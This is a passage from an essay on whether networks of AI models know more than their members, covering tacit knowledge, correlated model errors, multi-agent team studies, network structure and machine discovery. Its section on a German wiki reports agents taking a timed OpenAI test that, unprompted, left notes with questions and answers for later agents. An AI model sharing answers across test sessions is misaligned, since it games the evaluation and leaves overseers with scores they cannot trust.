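| At one bit per character | 50 terabytes | 110–200 |
| Without duplicates | 12.5 terabytes | 28–50 |
| Facts only, at 0.7 bits a word | 1.75 terabytes | 4–7 |

The last rows are very rough. The 0.7 figure is a belief about well-edited text, and forum posts surely contain less per word. Villalobos and colleagues may also have already removed some of the duplicates when they filtered for quality. Even so, under plausible assumptions the multiple falls from thousands to single figures, and a model with five trillion weights could hold most of what is left, though it would also need some of its weights for grammar and reasoning.

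This suggests that lack of space is no longer the main reason models lack facts. A model needs a hundred or a thousand exposures to a fact to store it well, and a fact that appears on a single web page falls far short of that. This fits Li's results, in which the models had learned nearly everything in the easy tiers and little in the seventh. Developers could fill some of these gaps by rewriting rare documents in many different ways and training on all the versions, if they knew which documents were worth rewriting.

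Public text is also only a small part of what people write. The blog Educating Silicon estimates that all the books ever published amount to 21 trillion tokens, stored chat messages to 650 trillion and stored email to 1,200 trillion. The messages and email together are about six times the stock of public text good enough for training. The blog also estimates that people produce about 150 trillion tokens a day in speech and writing combined, which matches that stock every two days. Most of this is of no lasting interest, but it includes nearly every instruction that foremen give on building sites.

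### Does looking something up count?

A model that lacks a fact can often search for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 44.4 to 51.4 per cent when the model could search the web and run code. Some people would say a model doesn't know what it has to look up.

Collective knowledge includes records, so humanity gets credit for what is in its libraries even if nobody alive has read it. A network that can search the same libraries ought to get the same credit, and so should an individual person we compare it with. The comparison then depends on what each can do with the documents, because someone who doesn't understand quantum mechanics can have every paper on it and still be unable to answer a question about it. GPQA reports that capable people from other fields, given unlimited web access, spent more than half an hour on each of its questions and got 34 per cent right,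 when guessing would have got them 25.

A system that can find the right document and apply it within seconds knows what the document says, if knowing means giving right answers reliably and using them in further work. Search also needs only one copy of a document, whereas model weights are bad at retaining what appears only once. But the system must be able to access that copy. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the whole web, including pages behind logins, holds 3,100 trillion tokens, but that search engines index only 510 trillion of them.

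### What people know and haven't written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. In an earlier book he worked out how cyclists stay upright. When the bicycle starts to fall, the rider steers into the fall. The sharpness of the turn should be proportional to the lean divided by the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and nobody has learned to ride by memorising it.

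The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser. No laboratory got one working from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, and some laboratories failed even with that help. The length of certain electrical leads, for example, turned out to matter, but a circuit diagram doesn't show it. Builders who had copied the layout of a working laser got the leads right without realising that their length was important.

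Once somebody has noticed the leads, they can state the knowledge in a sentence. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins therefore separates this kind of knowledge from two harder kinds. The first kind goes unsaid only because people keep it secret, don't bother to mention it or don't realise that others lack it. The second, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. The third belongs to a society, and includes how close to stand to a stranger and how to cycle through traffic in a particular city. Collins thinks people can pick up this third kind only by living among those who have it.

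In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that economists had thought too much about scientific knowledge and too little about a much more ordinary kind, knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows of opportunities that will be gone in a week. No central planner could collect all this before it went out of date. Hayek argued that prices let people act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users everywhere save tin, though few of them know why the price rose.

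An organisation can also know how to do something that none of its members fully understands. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a secret material for nuclear warheads that it had stopped making around 1989. The factory was gone, many of the workers had left and few records remained. Engineers rebuilt the process as well as they could, but the product wasn't right. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* later explained that the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed, and modern purification removed it. The original workers hadn't known about the impurity either, so the knowledge was in their practice, as it was for the Tukanoan women and their cassava.

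### How machines might get it

Polanyi's best-known example of tacit knowledge, that we can recognise a face without being able to say how, no longer works as an argument against machines. Computers now recognise faces very well because engineers trained a network on millions of labelled photographs, and nobody had to put the skill into words first. So a machine can learn a skill that a person can't explain, if there are enough recorded examples of her using it. The knowledge is still tacit once the network has it, because the network can't explain it either.

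The same has happened with at least one office skill. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied about 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced an assistant to suggest replies. The assistant had been trained on past conversations and their outcomes. Workers using it solved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled workers solved 34 per cent more, while the most experienced gained very little. The assistant seems to have picked up habits of the best workers that no manual contained, and passed them on. Workers who had used it also did somewhat better when it was out of order, so they had themselves learned some of what it had picked up from other workers.

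Support work is an unusually easy case, because the whole job is done in text and customers soon show whether the problem is solved. For manual work, companies can film people's hands or have them operate robots by remote control. But film doesn't record how hard the potter presses or what the clay feels like. Robots can make up for this by practising, as the fleets that packed phones and folded laundry did, but they then develop their own skill instead of acquiring the potter's.

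Sensors can collect much of the local knowledge Hayek had in mind. Ships broadcast their positions, and a factory can put a gauge on every machine for less than it would cost to interview the staff. Agents will also pick up many local facts as they work, such as which supplier answers the phone on Fridays. Providers retrain their models only every few weeks or months, so a fact that goes out of date within days has to be shared through a note or a live feed. The shipper's fellow traders also learned such facts this way.

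### What is only uncollected, and what resists

Most unwritten or unpublished knowledge seems to be collectable but not yet collected. Federal court files in the United States, for instance, are open to the public, but the courts charge ten cents a page, so downloading them all would cost about a billion dollars by Educating Silicon's estimate. Perhaps 20 trillion tokens of computer code exist, but less than a trillion are public. Knowledge about the valve on the old pump and the leads on the laser could also be collected. Machines lack such knowledge because of money, law, privacy and the fact that nobody has asked for it, and any of those can change.

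People can also start withholding what they know once they learn that someone is collecting it. An experienced technician who suspects that the camera above her bench is being used to train her replacement has good reason to do the most skilled part of her work out of its view. Traders who profit from knowing something first will not type it into a shared system. As recording becomes cheaper, such people may do more to avoid it.

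Other knowledge does not exist until people have to make a decision, so no one can collect it earlier. A family may not know how much rent would make them move until the landlord raises it, and if asked beforehand they would guess badly. The prices Hayek described work partly because they make people decide. A network could observe people's choices and often predict the next one well, but like everyone else, it would learn the actual decision only after they made it.

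Fogbank shows a limit of recording. Even if engineers in 1980 had logged every temperature and filmed every step, their records would have missed the detail that mattered unless somebody had also measured the impurity. Trying to record everything doesn't remove the need to know what is important, because each sensor measures only what its designers chose. The safest way to preserve such a practice is to keep doing it without changes, and the only advantage machines have over people there is that they don't retire.

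Machines can acquire physical skills more easily through their own practice than by transfer from people. A potter's knowledge is partly about her own fingers, so a robot with a rubber gripper couldn't use most of it even if she could transmit it perfectly. The robot may still learn to make equally good pots by trial and error. The network would then have the ability without ever having obtained her knowledge. Today's robots can learn few manual jobs this way, so machines still lack most of people's manual knowledge.

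Collins put social knowledge at the far end, arguing that machines could not acquire it without taking part in society. Language models have weakened his case, because they learned to handle jokes, politeness and changes of tone in dozens of languages by training on records of other people taking part. His point still partly holds, because social conventions keep changing. People decide what counts as rude or out of date by how they treat each other, and a model trained last spring reflects the conventions of that time. Machines can follow these changes closely if people keep supplying examples, but they will always be slightly behind as long as people set the conventions.

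## Does a group of connected machines know more than its members?

A single model already holds much of what people have written down, so a network of copies knows more than one copy only if the copies find out different things. Suppose 10,000 copies each pick one of 10,000 research topics at random. The chance that no copy picks a given topic is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.368, so the copies cover about 6,321 topics and miss the other 3,679. If the copies all pick the same topic because they have the same preference, 9,999 of them repeat the work of one. A coordinator could cover every topic by assigning each copy a different one.

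But a list contains only topics that somebody has already thought of. When the copies have to come up with ideas themselves, the number of different ideas they find depends on how alike the copies are.

### How alike are different models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same nine words.

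*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed some of this data and found that the scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests, which score about 0.1 because they share no subject. Two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with about 61 per cent of the pairs that Jiang and colleagues reported. So the models do repeat each other, but much of the measured similarity comes from their answering the same request.

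Counting ideas avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The 750 answers contained only 37 different comparisons, and 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. People might do no better, because rivers have stood for time since Heraclitus, and neither paper has usable human answers to compare. Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did compare models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

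Rewording the request helps somewhat. Across 12 topics, the most common idea made up 48 per cent of the answers that could be classified. When the prompt asked for something other than the obvious metaphor, its share fell to about 35 per cent. But the number of different ideas rose too little to rule out chance.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the researchers compared 349 models and found 42 per cent agreement when both were wrong, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors,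 and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Some of this agreement must come from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. And when the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will both be marked wrong for the same answer. Such questions probably account for a larger share of the best models' recorded errors, which may partly explain why those models agree most. Whatever the cause, a network can't treat agreement among its members as strong evidence that they are right.

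### What a vote can add

Averaging many estimates cancels out the errors that differ and keeps the ones that are shared. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies a formula from survey statistics to this. If n estimates have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as good as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With ρ at 0.5, three copies are worth 1.5 independent ones, and ten thousand are worth just under two. However large n gets, the result never exceeds 1/ρ.

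Using different models makes their mistakes less correlated, but not independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models as observers of a teammate in the card game Hanabi. In one test with a mix of four Claude models, the observers were right 74.5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, all three observers of a teammate would have been wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 12.2 per cent, mainly because some teammates were hard for every model to read.

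Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, worked out how much a group could gain by choosing among its members' answers. If every member is wrong on a question, neither a vote nor a router (a program that decides which model should answer) can get it right. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17, so no such method could score above 94.8 per cent. That is about two and a half times as many shared failures as one would predict from the correlations between pairs of models, though the estimate rests on those 17 problems.

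The models still had room to improve below that ceiling. On a harder multiple-choice test, the best of 15 models scored 85 per cent, while someone who picked a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have scored 97 per cent. Part of that gap is luck, because with ten options per question, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 79 per cent of the time. When Chen asked a set of science questions without giving any options, all the models missed the same 12.7 per cent of them.

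Chen also tried to build a router that would capture the gain. On an easier mix of questions, perfect routing would have beaten the best model by 4.4 percentage points. A trained router added half a point, which is within the range of chance, and stronger routers did worse than the best model alone. A language model that had read a summary of every model's strengths sent every question to the same model. Often some model in the group had the right answer, but nothing in the question showed which one. If knowing means reliably giving right answers, a group like that doesn't know much more than its best member.

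Chen's ceiling applies only when a group chooses among answers its members already have. The nurse and the pharmacist reached an answer that neither had beforehand, so voting could not have produced it.

Letting models discuss a question before they answer might therefore help more than voting, but the results so far have mostly been disappointing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a 2025 finding that most of the benefit of debates between models comes from the vote at the end. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models decided how bets on real events had turned out. Their errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and deliberation made the results worse because the models could persuade each other to accept wrong answers. Models in debates like these usually start with much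 the same information, so they have little to pool.

### Does the group beat its best member?

A common test of collective intelligence is whether a group does better than its best member would alone. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, applied this test to MoltBook, a social network for AI agents with over two million members. They added their own agents, disguised as ordinary members, which posted three kinds of task and left the others to respond.

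For the hardest kind, Li and colleagues posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Only 35 got any comments. At least one comment gave the right answer for 0.19 per cent of all the questions, while GPT-5.2 alone got 7.0 per cent right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got 15.7 per cent. Of the 35 questions with comments, some commenter answered four correctly, but the discussion reached the right answer on only three. GPT-5.2 alone got five of the 35 right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone got seven. Most comments were praise or small talk. When the researchers removed the answers and gave the remaining comments to nine models as hints, three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

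The second task resembled the example of the nurse and the pharmacist. One agent asked a simple arithmetic question, such as a basketball player's total score over four years, and others supplied the facts in separate comments. Of 103 such posts, 93 got no reply from outside the experiment. The other ten got 17 comments. Twelve of these were attempts to solve the problem, and 11 of those were right. The third task was just to continue a sequence of numbers. Of 50 posts, 35 got no reply. The rest got 17 comments, six of which had the correct next number.

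These results are better evidence about MoltBook than about what connected agents can do. The platform's two million members could communicate openly, but they had no reason to read any particular post. Nobody had told the agents to solve problems, and a stranger who posts exam questions on a human social network won't get many answers either. The arithmetic task does show that agents could combine facts from different sources when they tried, though 12 attempts is a small sample.

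*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied teams that did have jobs to do. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the other three, the agents worked under a coordinator, talked directly to each other, or did both. Every team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows how the success rate changed relative to the single agent, from the worst kind of team to the best.

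| Task | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Workplace tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The average over all tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and a single agent 34.9 per cent. One member could study company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks had no parts that agents could usefully work on separately. To make a stone wall, an agent looks up the recipe, puts the stones in place and then crafts the wall. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check which materials were available, and used much of their budget on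 messages between agents.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will be useful for fewer tasks as models improve. But the study used models from 2025 or earlier, and its tests of software and command-line work had only 20 tasks each.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of organisation, but they put networks at a disadvantage. People usually connect 10,000 machines to get 10,000 times the computing power, and the teams in the study got no extra power. The study shows that dividing a fixed amount of work helps when the parts are separate, which is also when members learn different things.

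### Notes on a wiki

In June 2026, agents taking a timed test for OpenAI began leaving notes for each other on a few small German wikis, though nobody had told them to cooperate. The test asked for a number from a public statistics site, paused, and then asked variations of the same question, five or six in all. Each agent lasted an hour or two and remembered nothing afterwards. An agent that had reached the fourth question wrote down what it had been asked and what it had answered, which could help another agent that was still on the second.

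De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the complete record in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*. Excluding human accounts, the record contains 13,661 edits under 3,099 usernames. Their main analysis covers the 1,201 usernames that wrote on pages about the test questions.

The wiki served as a memory that outlasted the agents who wrote it, but it was badly organised. Its 3,769 pages had only 1,022 links between them, and 88 per cent of pages had no incoming link. No agent built an index. An agent could find a page only by guessing its name or checking the list of latest edits. An answer that had dropped off the list was still on the wiki, but most newcomers had no way to find it.

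When an agent added to a page that was new to it, the page appeared in the last 100 edits 89 per cent of the time. A page that accounted for a fifth of those edits had about a one in five chance of being chosen. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers, a page with ten recent edits was eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as a page with one. The number of past writers made little difference once a page had a few. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simple model in which each agent either starts a page or picks a recent edit at random, regardless of what the page is about.

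The good fit doesn't prove that the agents ignored what the pages were about. Agents with the same task started at about the same time, so the pages they needed were usually recent. Picking a recent page could have been a sensible way to find the right one.

Copying also explains the agents' usernames and wording. They could choose any name, yet they built 1,201 names from 256 pieces, such as "Agent", "Helper" and "Scout". If two in ten of the most recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too. The fourth question was "R4" on some pages and "#4" on others, and newcomers mostly used whichever form was already on the page. When one form was more common on the page and the other in the latest edits, they followed the page 72 per cent of the time.

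A shared vocabulary is useful, and it doesn't matter much which words the agents settle on. But if they adopted answers in the same way, one early mistake could mislead every agent that came later. De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who writes first could steer such a group, including on what the right answer is. Their evidence covers page choices, names and wording, though. Agents might check a number more carefully than a nickname, and the study didn't measure whether false answers spread or whether the notes improved the agents' scores.

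### Is it best to connect everyone?

The argument from sharing assumes that the faster members learn what the others know, the more the group will know. Several models and experiments suggest that this assumption can be false, because people who see the same promising idea early may all stop looking for a better one.

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated a hundred agents looking for the best solution to a problem made up of 20 yes-or-no choices, where the value of each choice depended on several others. At each step, an agent copied a neighbour who had a better solution. Otherwise, it changed one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped. When all the agents were connected to each other, a good early solution soon spread to the whole group, and then no agent could improve on it with a single change. In sparse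 networks, good solutions spread slowly, so agents had time to explore other solutions. These groups did worse than the fully connected ones at first but better in the end.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a related effect in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his model, scientists choose between a familiar option and a new one that is better, and they learn about the new one only while somebody is using it. Suppose an old treatment works for half of patients and a new one for 60 per cent. Three doctors each try the new one on ten patients, and drop it if fewer than half recover. Each doctor has a 17 per cent chance of being misled. If the three don't talk, the chance that all of them drop the better treatment is 0.17 cubed, or about 0.5 per cent. If they pool their 30 patients, the chance that fewer than half recover and all three drop it is about 10 per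 cent. The pooled result is more reliable than any one doctor's, but when it is wrong, no doctor keeps using the new treatment, so none of them can discover the mistake.

Groups that work separately can also develop different things and combine them later. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd tested this in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups* (2016). Players developed remedies for a virus in a computer game, and the best remedies needed ingredients from two separate lines of work. Players who could always see everyone else's results tended to converge on one line. Groups split into smaller parts with occasional contact kept working on both lines and made more progress. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* reports that groups which built up knowledge separately and then pooled it found successful combinations that fully connected groups didn't.

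*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* suggests that hunter-gatherers benefit from something similar, because they live in separate camps and visit each other. In one study that the review cites, the BaYaka of Central Africa used 32 medicinal plants, but no individual knew all of them. The review also describes modelling in which an intermediate number of connections works best, because too many make the group lose its variety and too few keep it from combining what its members know.

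Other results favour connecting everyone more closely. In *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a map for oil in an online game. Every player saw the results of three others. Groups in which news could reach everyone in a few steps found more oil than groups in which it travelled slowly. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues showed in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that Zollman's effect appears only when a problem is hard to learn about, with few scientists, little data and options that are almost equally good. If each of the doctors treats 100 patients instead of ten, for example, the chance that the pooled result misleads them all falls below one in a thousand.

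Connections have uses other than finding new ideas. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* notes that useful inventions spread faster in densely connected societies and are less likely to die out. In the simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, better-connected groups became more skilled but maintained fewer different skills.

These findings are compatible because the two problems differed. The oil map had one main peak, so early success pointed people in the right direction, while Lazer and Friedman's problem had many false peaks. Full connection is a good choice if the early evidence is usually right or the group can easily change its answer later. It is riskier if the group settles on an answer and then stops collecting evidence that could correct it.

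Results for learning programs also depend on the task. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022), Nisioti and colleagues had groups of programs learn to make new items by combining old ones, as the virus game's players did. Each program learned by trial and error and gave its neighbours in the network records of its experience. Networks that alternated between sharing within small clusters and sharing between them did best overall. Sharing helped less when there was a single clear path to follow.

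Language models have shown hints of the same thing. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024), Li and other Google researchers let each model in a debate see only some of the others' answers. Accuracy was about the same as when every model saw every answer, or better, and the debates took less computation because the models had less to read. But Kim, Gu and colleagues found that agents doing web research did best when they could all talk to each other, and did much worse than a single agent when they worked separately. The separate agents had variety but never compared or pooled their results.

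Copies of one model gain less from working separately than people do. Three doctors who don't talk to each other may disagree, because they trained in different places and have different patients. Three copies given the same question will probably start with the same approach, so an engineer who wants variety has to separate them and also give them different data or instructions.

A network of machines also has a simpler way to avoid settling on one option too early. It can share every result at once and still assign a tenth of its copies to keep testing the unpopular option. Human science relies on stubborn researchers and rival laboratories for this, since few people would agree to spend ten years of their careers on an idea they think is wrong. Copies have no careers to risk, but someone still has to decide which unpopular options are worth testing.

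### Knowing that the others know

Even a network that shares everything faces the problem of lost messages, which Halpern and Moses analysed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1984). Suppose the nurse and the pharmacist want to switch a patient's drug at the same moment, and neither will act unless the plan is common knowledge. They can communicate only through a system that sometimes loses messages.

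Messages over such a system can't create common knowledge that wasn't there at the start. Suppose the two did reach common knowledge after, say, six delivered messages. Whoever sent the sixth can't be sure that it arrived, so she can't rule out that only five did. Common knowledge has to hold in every situation that at least one of them can't rule out, so it must already have existed after five messages. By the same reasoning it existed after four, then three, and so on back to before anyone had sent anything.

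Uncertain timing causes the same trouble even when no messages are lost. Suppose each message arrives either at once or a second later, and the receiver can't tell which. The nurse has to wait a second to be sure the pharmacist has the message. The pharmacist doesn't know when that second began, so she has to wait longer to be sure the nurse is sure. Each further level takes another second, and common knowledge has infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it.

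Halpern and Moses also described weaker conditions that are enough for most purposes. Everyone may learn a fact within a few seconds of each other, or just eventually, and may learn that the others know it in the same way. If everyone has an accurate clock and every message is sure to arrive within a known time, they can agree in advance to treat a fact as shared from noon onwards. Economists have a version based on probability, in which everyone is nearly certain of a fact and nearly certain that the others are too. Repeating messages makes this easy to achieve. If one message in a hundred is lost, independently of the others, then all ten copies of a message are lost only once in 10²⁰ attempts.

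The theorem therefore rules out perfectly coordinated action over unreliable connections, but it does little to limit how much a network can know. An agent that looks up a drug interaction needs the entry to exist and be correct, whether or not it knows that every other agent has read it.

Dividing up work doesn't need common knowledge either. If two agents guess what the other is doing, they may both skip a topic or both do it. A central register can prevent this by assigning each agent the next free topic. If the reply gets lost, the agent can ask again and get the same answer. This way, 10,000 copies could cover all 10,000 topics without any of them knowing what the others were doing.

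## Can machines produce knowledge that people lack?

The easiest way for a network to learn something new is to combine facts that different people have published. The information scientist Don Swanson did this in 1986, before computers could help much. Some medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump together. Other papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that nobody had connected the two literatures directly. Swanson worked through the titles by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

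Swanson called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes how he later linked magnesium with migraine in the same way. His conclusion about fish oil was only plausible, whereas the conclusion in the case of the nurse and the pharmacist followed logically from what they knew. Thick blood might be an effect of Raynaud's instead of a cause, in which case thinning it would do nothing. The two literatures together gave a good reason to run a trial, but they didn't contain the knowledge that fish oil works.

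In a trial at Albany Medical College, researchers gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that after six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack in the cold rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes. Only patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease benefited. Among these patients, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 on fish oil and one of the nine on olive oil. If fish oil made no difference, at least five of those six patients would be in the fish-oil group by chance about 12 per cent of the time.

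In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) cited an early report of the trial to support his method. The report is encouraging, but the trial was small. More than 35 years later, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, a review of research on Raynaud's, cites the trial and concludes only that fish oil may help.

Fish oil is also much easier to recognize as a good idea after somebody has suggested it. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked everything with an indirect link to Raynaud's by the number of links, and fish oil came 1,025th. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only papers from before 1986 and filtered out most of the linking concepts, which moved fish oil from 128th place to 45th under the better of two ranking rules. A doctor using the improved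 list in 1986 would still have had 44 other ideas to try first. Even that result makes the method look better than it is, because, as Bekhuis notes, developers usually test such programs on the discoveries Swanson had already made.

In mathematics, a match between a known result and an open problem can sometimes be confirmed without an experiment, because a proof holds regardless of context. Scientific American reports that Google's model Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, apparently without the paper's author realising it. But the solution was already in the human record, and Gemini's contribution was to find it.

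### A million untested pairs

The economist Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of the economy in which new ideas come from combining old ones. If there are A ideas, they form

A(A − 1) / 2

pairs, so 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which 1 per cent of pairs lead to a useful new idea. The first round produces about 49, and the resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs. People have already tried 4,950 of these, and the other 6,076 produce 61 more ideas. Growth looks roughly exponential for a few rounds, but from the sixth round on, each round produces so many ideas that all the earlier ones together hardly count.

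Connecting two groups that have never been in contact immediately creates many new pairs of ideas. If each group has 1,000 ideas, with none in common, each has 499,500 possible pairs, or 999,000 in total. Together they have 2,000 ideas and 1,999,000 pairs, so the connection adds a million pairs, each combining an idea from one group with an idea from the other. If 1 per cent of those are useful, the groups could make 10,000 new discoveries.

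Somebody still has to test the new pairs to find the useful ones. Suppose the two groups can test 5,000 pairs a year between them. They make about 50 useful discoveries a year before they connect and about 50 afterwards, because neither had run out of pairs to test. Testing the million new pairs would take 200 years. Weitzman concluded the same about economic growth in general, that the ultimate limit lies less in generating ideas than in processing them into usable form.

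Connection helps more if someone can tell which pairs look promising. If good judgement raised the share of tested pairs that prove useful from 1 to 3 per cent, the groups would make 150 discoveries a year with the same laboratories. A model that has read both literatures could plausibly supply some of that judgement. Older programs mostly counted links, and their rankings of fish oil suggest that they supplied little.

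### Imitation and experience

Some psychologists doubt that language models can contribute much that is new. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) that such models are very good at passing on what people already know, but that discovery requires testing ideas against the world. In one of their experiments, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler (which usually goes with a compass), a teapot with a round base, and a stove. Most children and nearly all adults chose the teapot. Models were about as good as people at identifying which objects belong together, but they were generally worse at choosing the one that would work, with GPT-4 coming closest to the children's performance.

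*Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Gopnik and two colleagues, develops the idea by comparing language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. This seems to describe correctly how models get most of what they know. But models could still add knowledge, since the older technologies did. In Hayek's example, the price of tin led people to respond to a shortage that hardly any of them had heard of, and Swanson could not have connected fish oil with Raynaud's without a medical index. The objection is stronger when it comes to testing, because a model that has only read about the world can propose the fish oil trial but can't learn its outcome by reading more.

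David Silver and Richard Sutton, both known for their work on programs that learn by trial and error, replied to this kind of worry in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They agree that imitating people will not take machines far beyond people, but they expect future agents to learn mainly by acting and observing the results. For example, an agent might learn about nutrition from its user's heart rate and sleep.

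The best-known example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017. It started with only the rules of chess, Go or shogi and learned by playing against itself. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to select which to explore. After each game, training adjusted the network's weights so that its initial move choices came closer to those the search had produced, and its predictions of the winner became more accurate. These changes improved later searches. Within a day, AlphaZero could beat the strongest existing programs, which could already beat every human player.

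About 5,000 processors played AlphaZero's training games, and one network learned from all the games. This sharing made the process thousands of times faster, but the knowledge came from the search and from the rules, which determined who had won. If the processors had pooled only the evaluations of the first, untrained network, they would have had 5,000 copies of random guesses.

AlphaZero learned some things about chess that were new to people but that people could learn. In a study by Lisa Schut and colleagues, published in 2025, four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated ideas from AlphaZero's play, and all four then did better on new positions of the same kind. Chess is an easy case, though, because its rules are complete and every game has an undisputed result. Outside games, mathematics comes closest to meeting those conditions.

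### Proofs nobody had

A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program can therefore try many proofs and keep only those that pass, much as AlphaZero tracked who won. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more through practice.

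Most models write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which is harder to check. In a test called First Proof, mathematicians gave models ten problems whose solutions the mathematicians had found but not yet published. The Sociable reports that in the first round, models confidently offered proofs for all ten, but only two held up under expert review. In a second round with newer models, according to Scientific American, at least one system essentially solved six or seven of the ten. Because the mathematicians already had the answers, the test shows that models can produce research-level proofs without a published solution to draw on, but not that they can prove results people have not.

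In May 2026, an OpenAI model produced knowledge that people lacked by disproving a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only very slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with about n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero, which is faster growth than he conjectured. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI sent the proof to outside mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

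In *A Discovery by Accident?*, the blogger vzocca accepts the proof but calls it a product of "truth-blind generation". On this view, the model produced text with no regard for whether it was true, and nine mathematicians judged whether it was. That may describe the model fairly, but it matters less to the question of collective knowledge, because the group, including the model and its checkers, now knows something that nobody knew in April. The Tukanoan cooks also keep a method that works without knowing why. But if the model can't tell its good proofs from its bad ones, its knowledge is only as good as the checking that others do.

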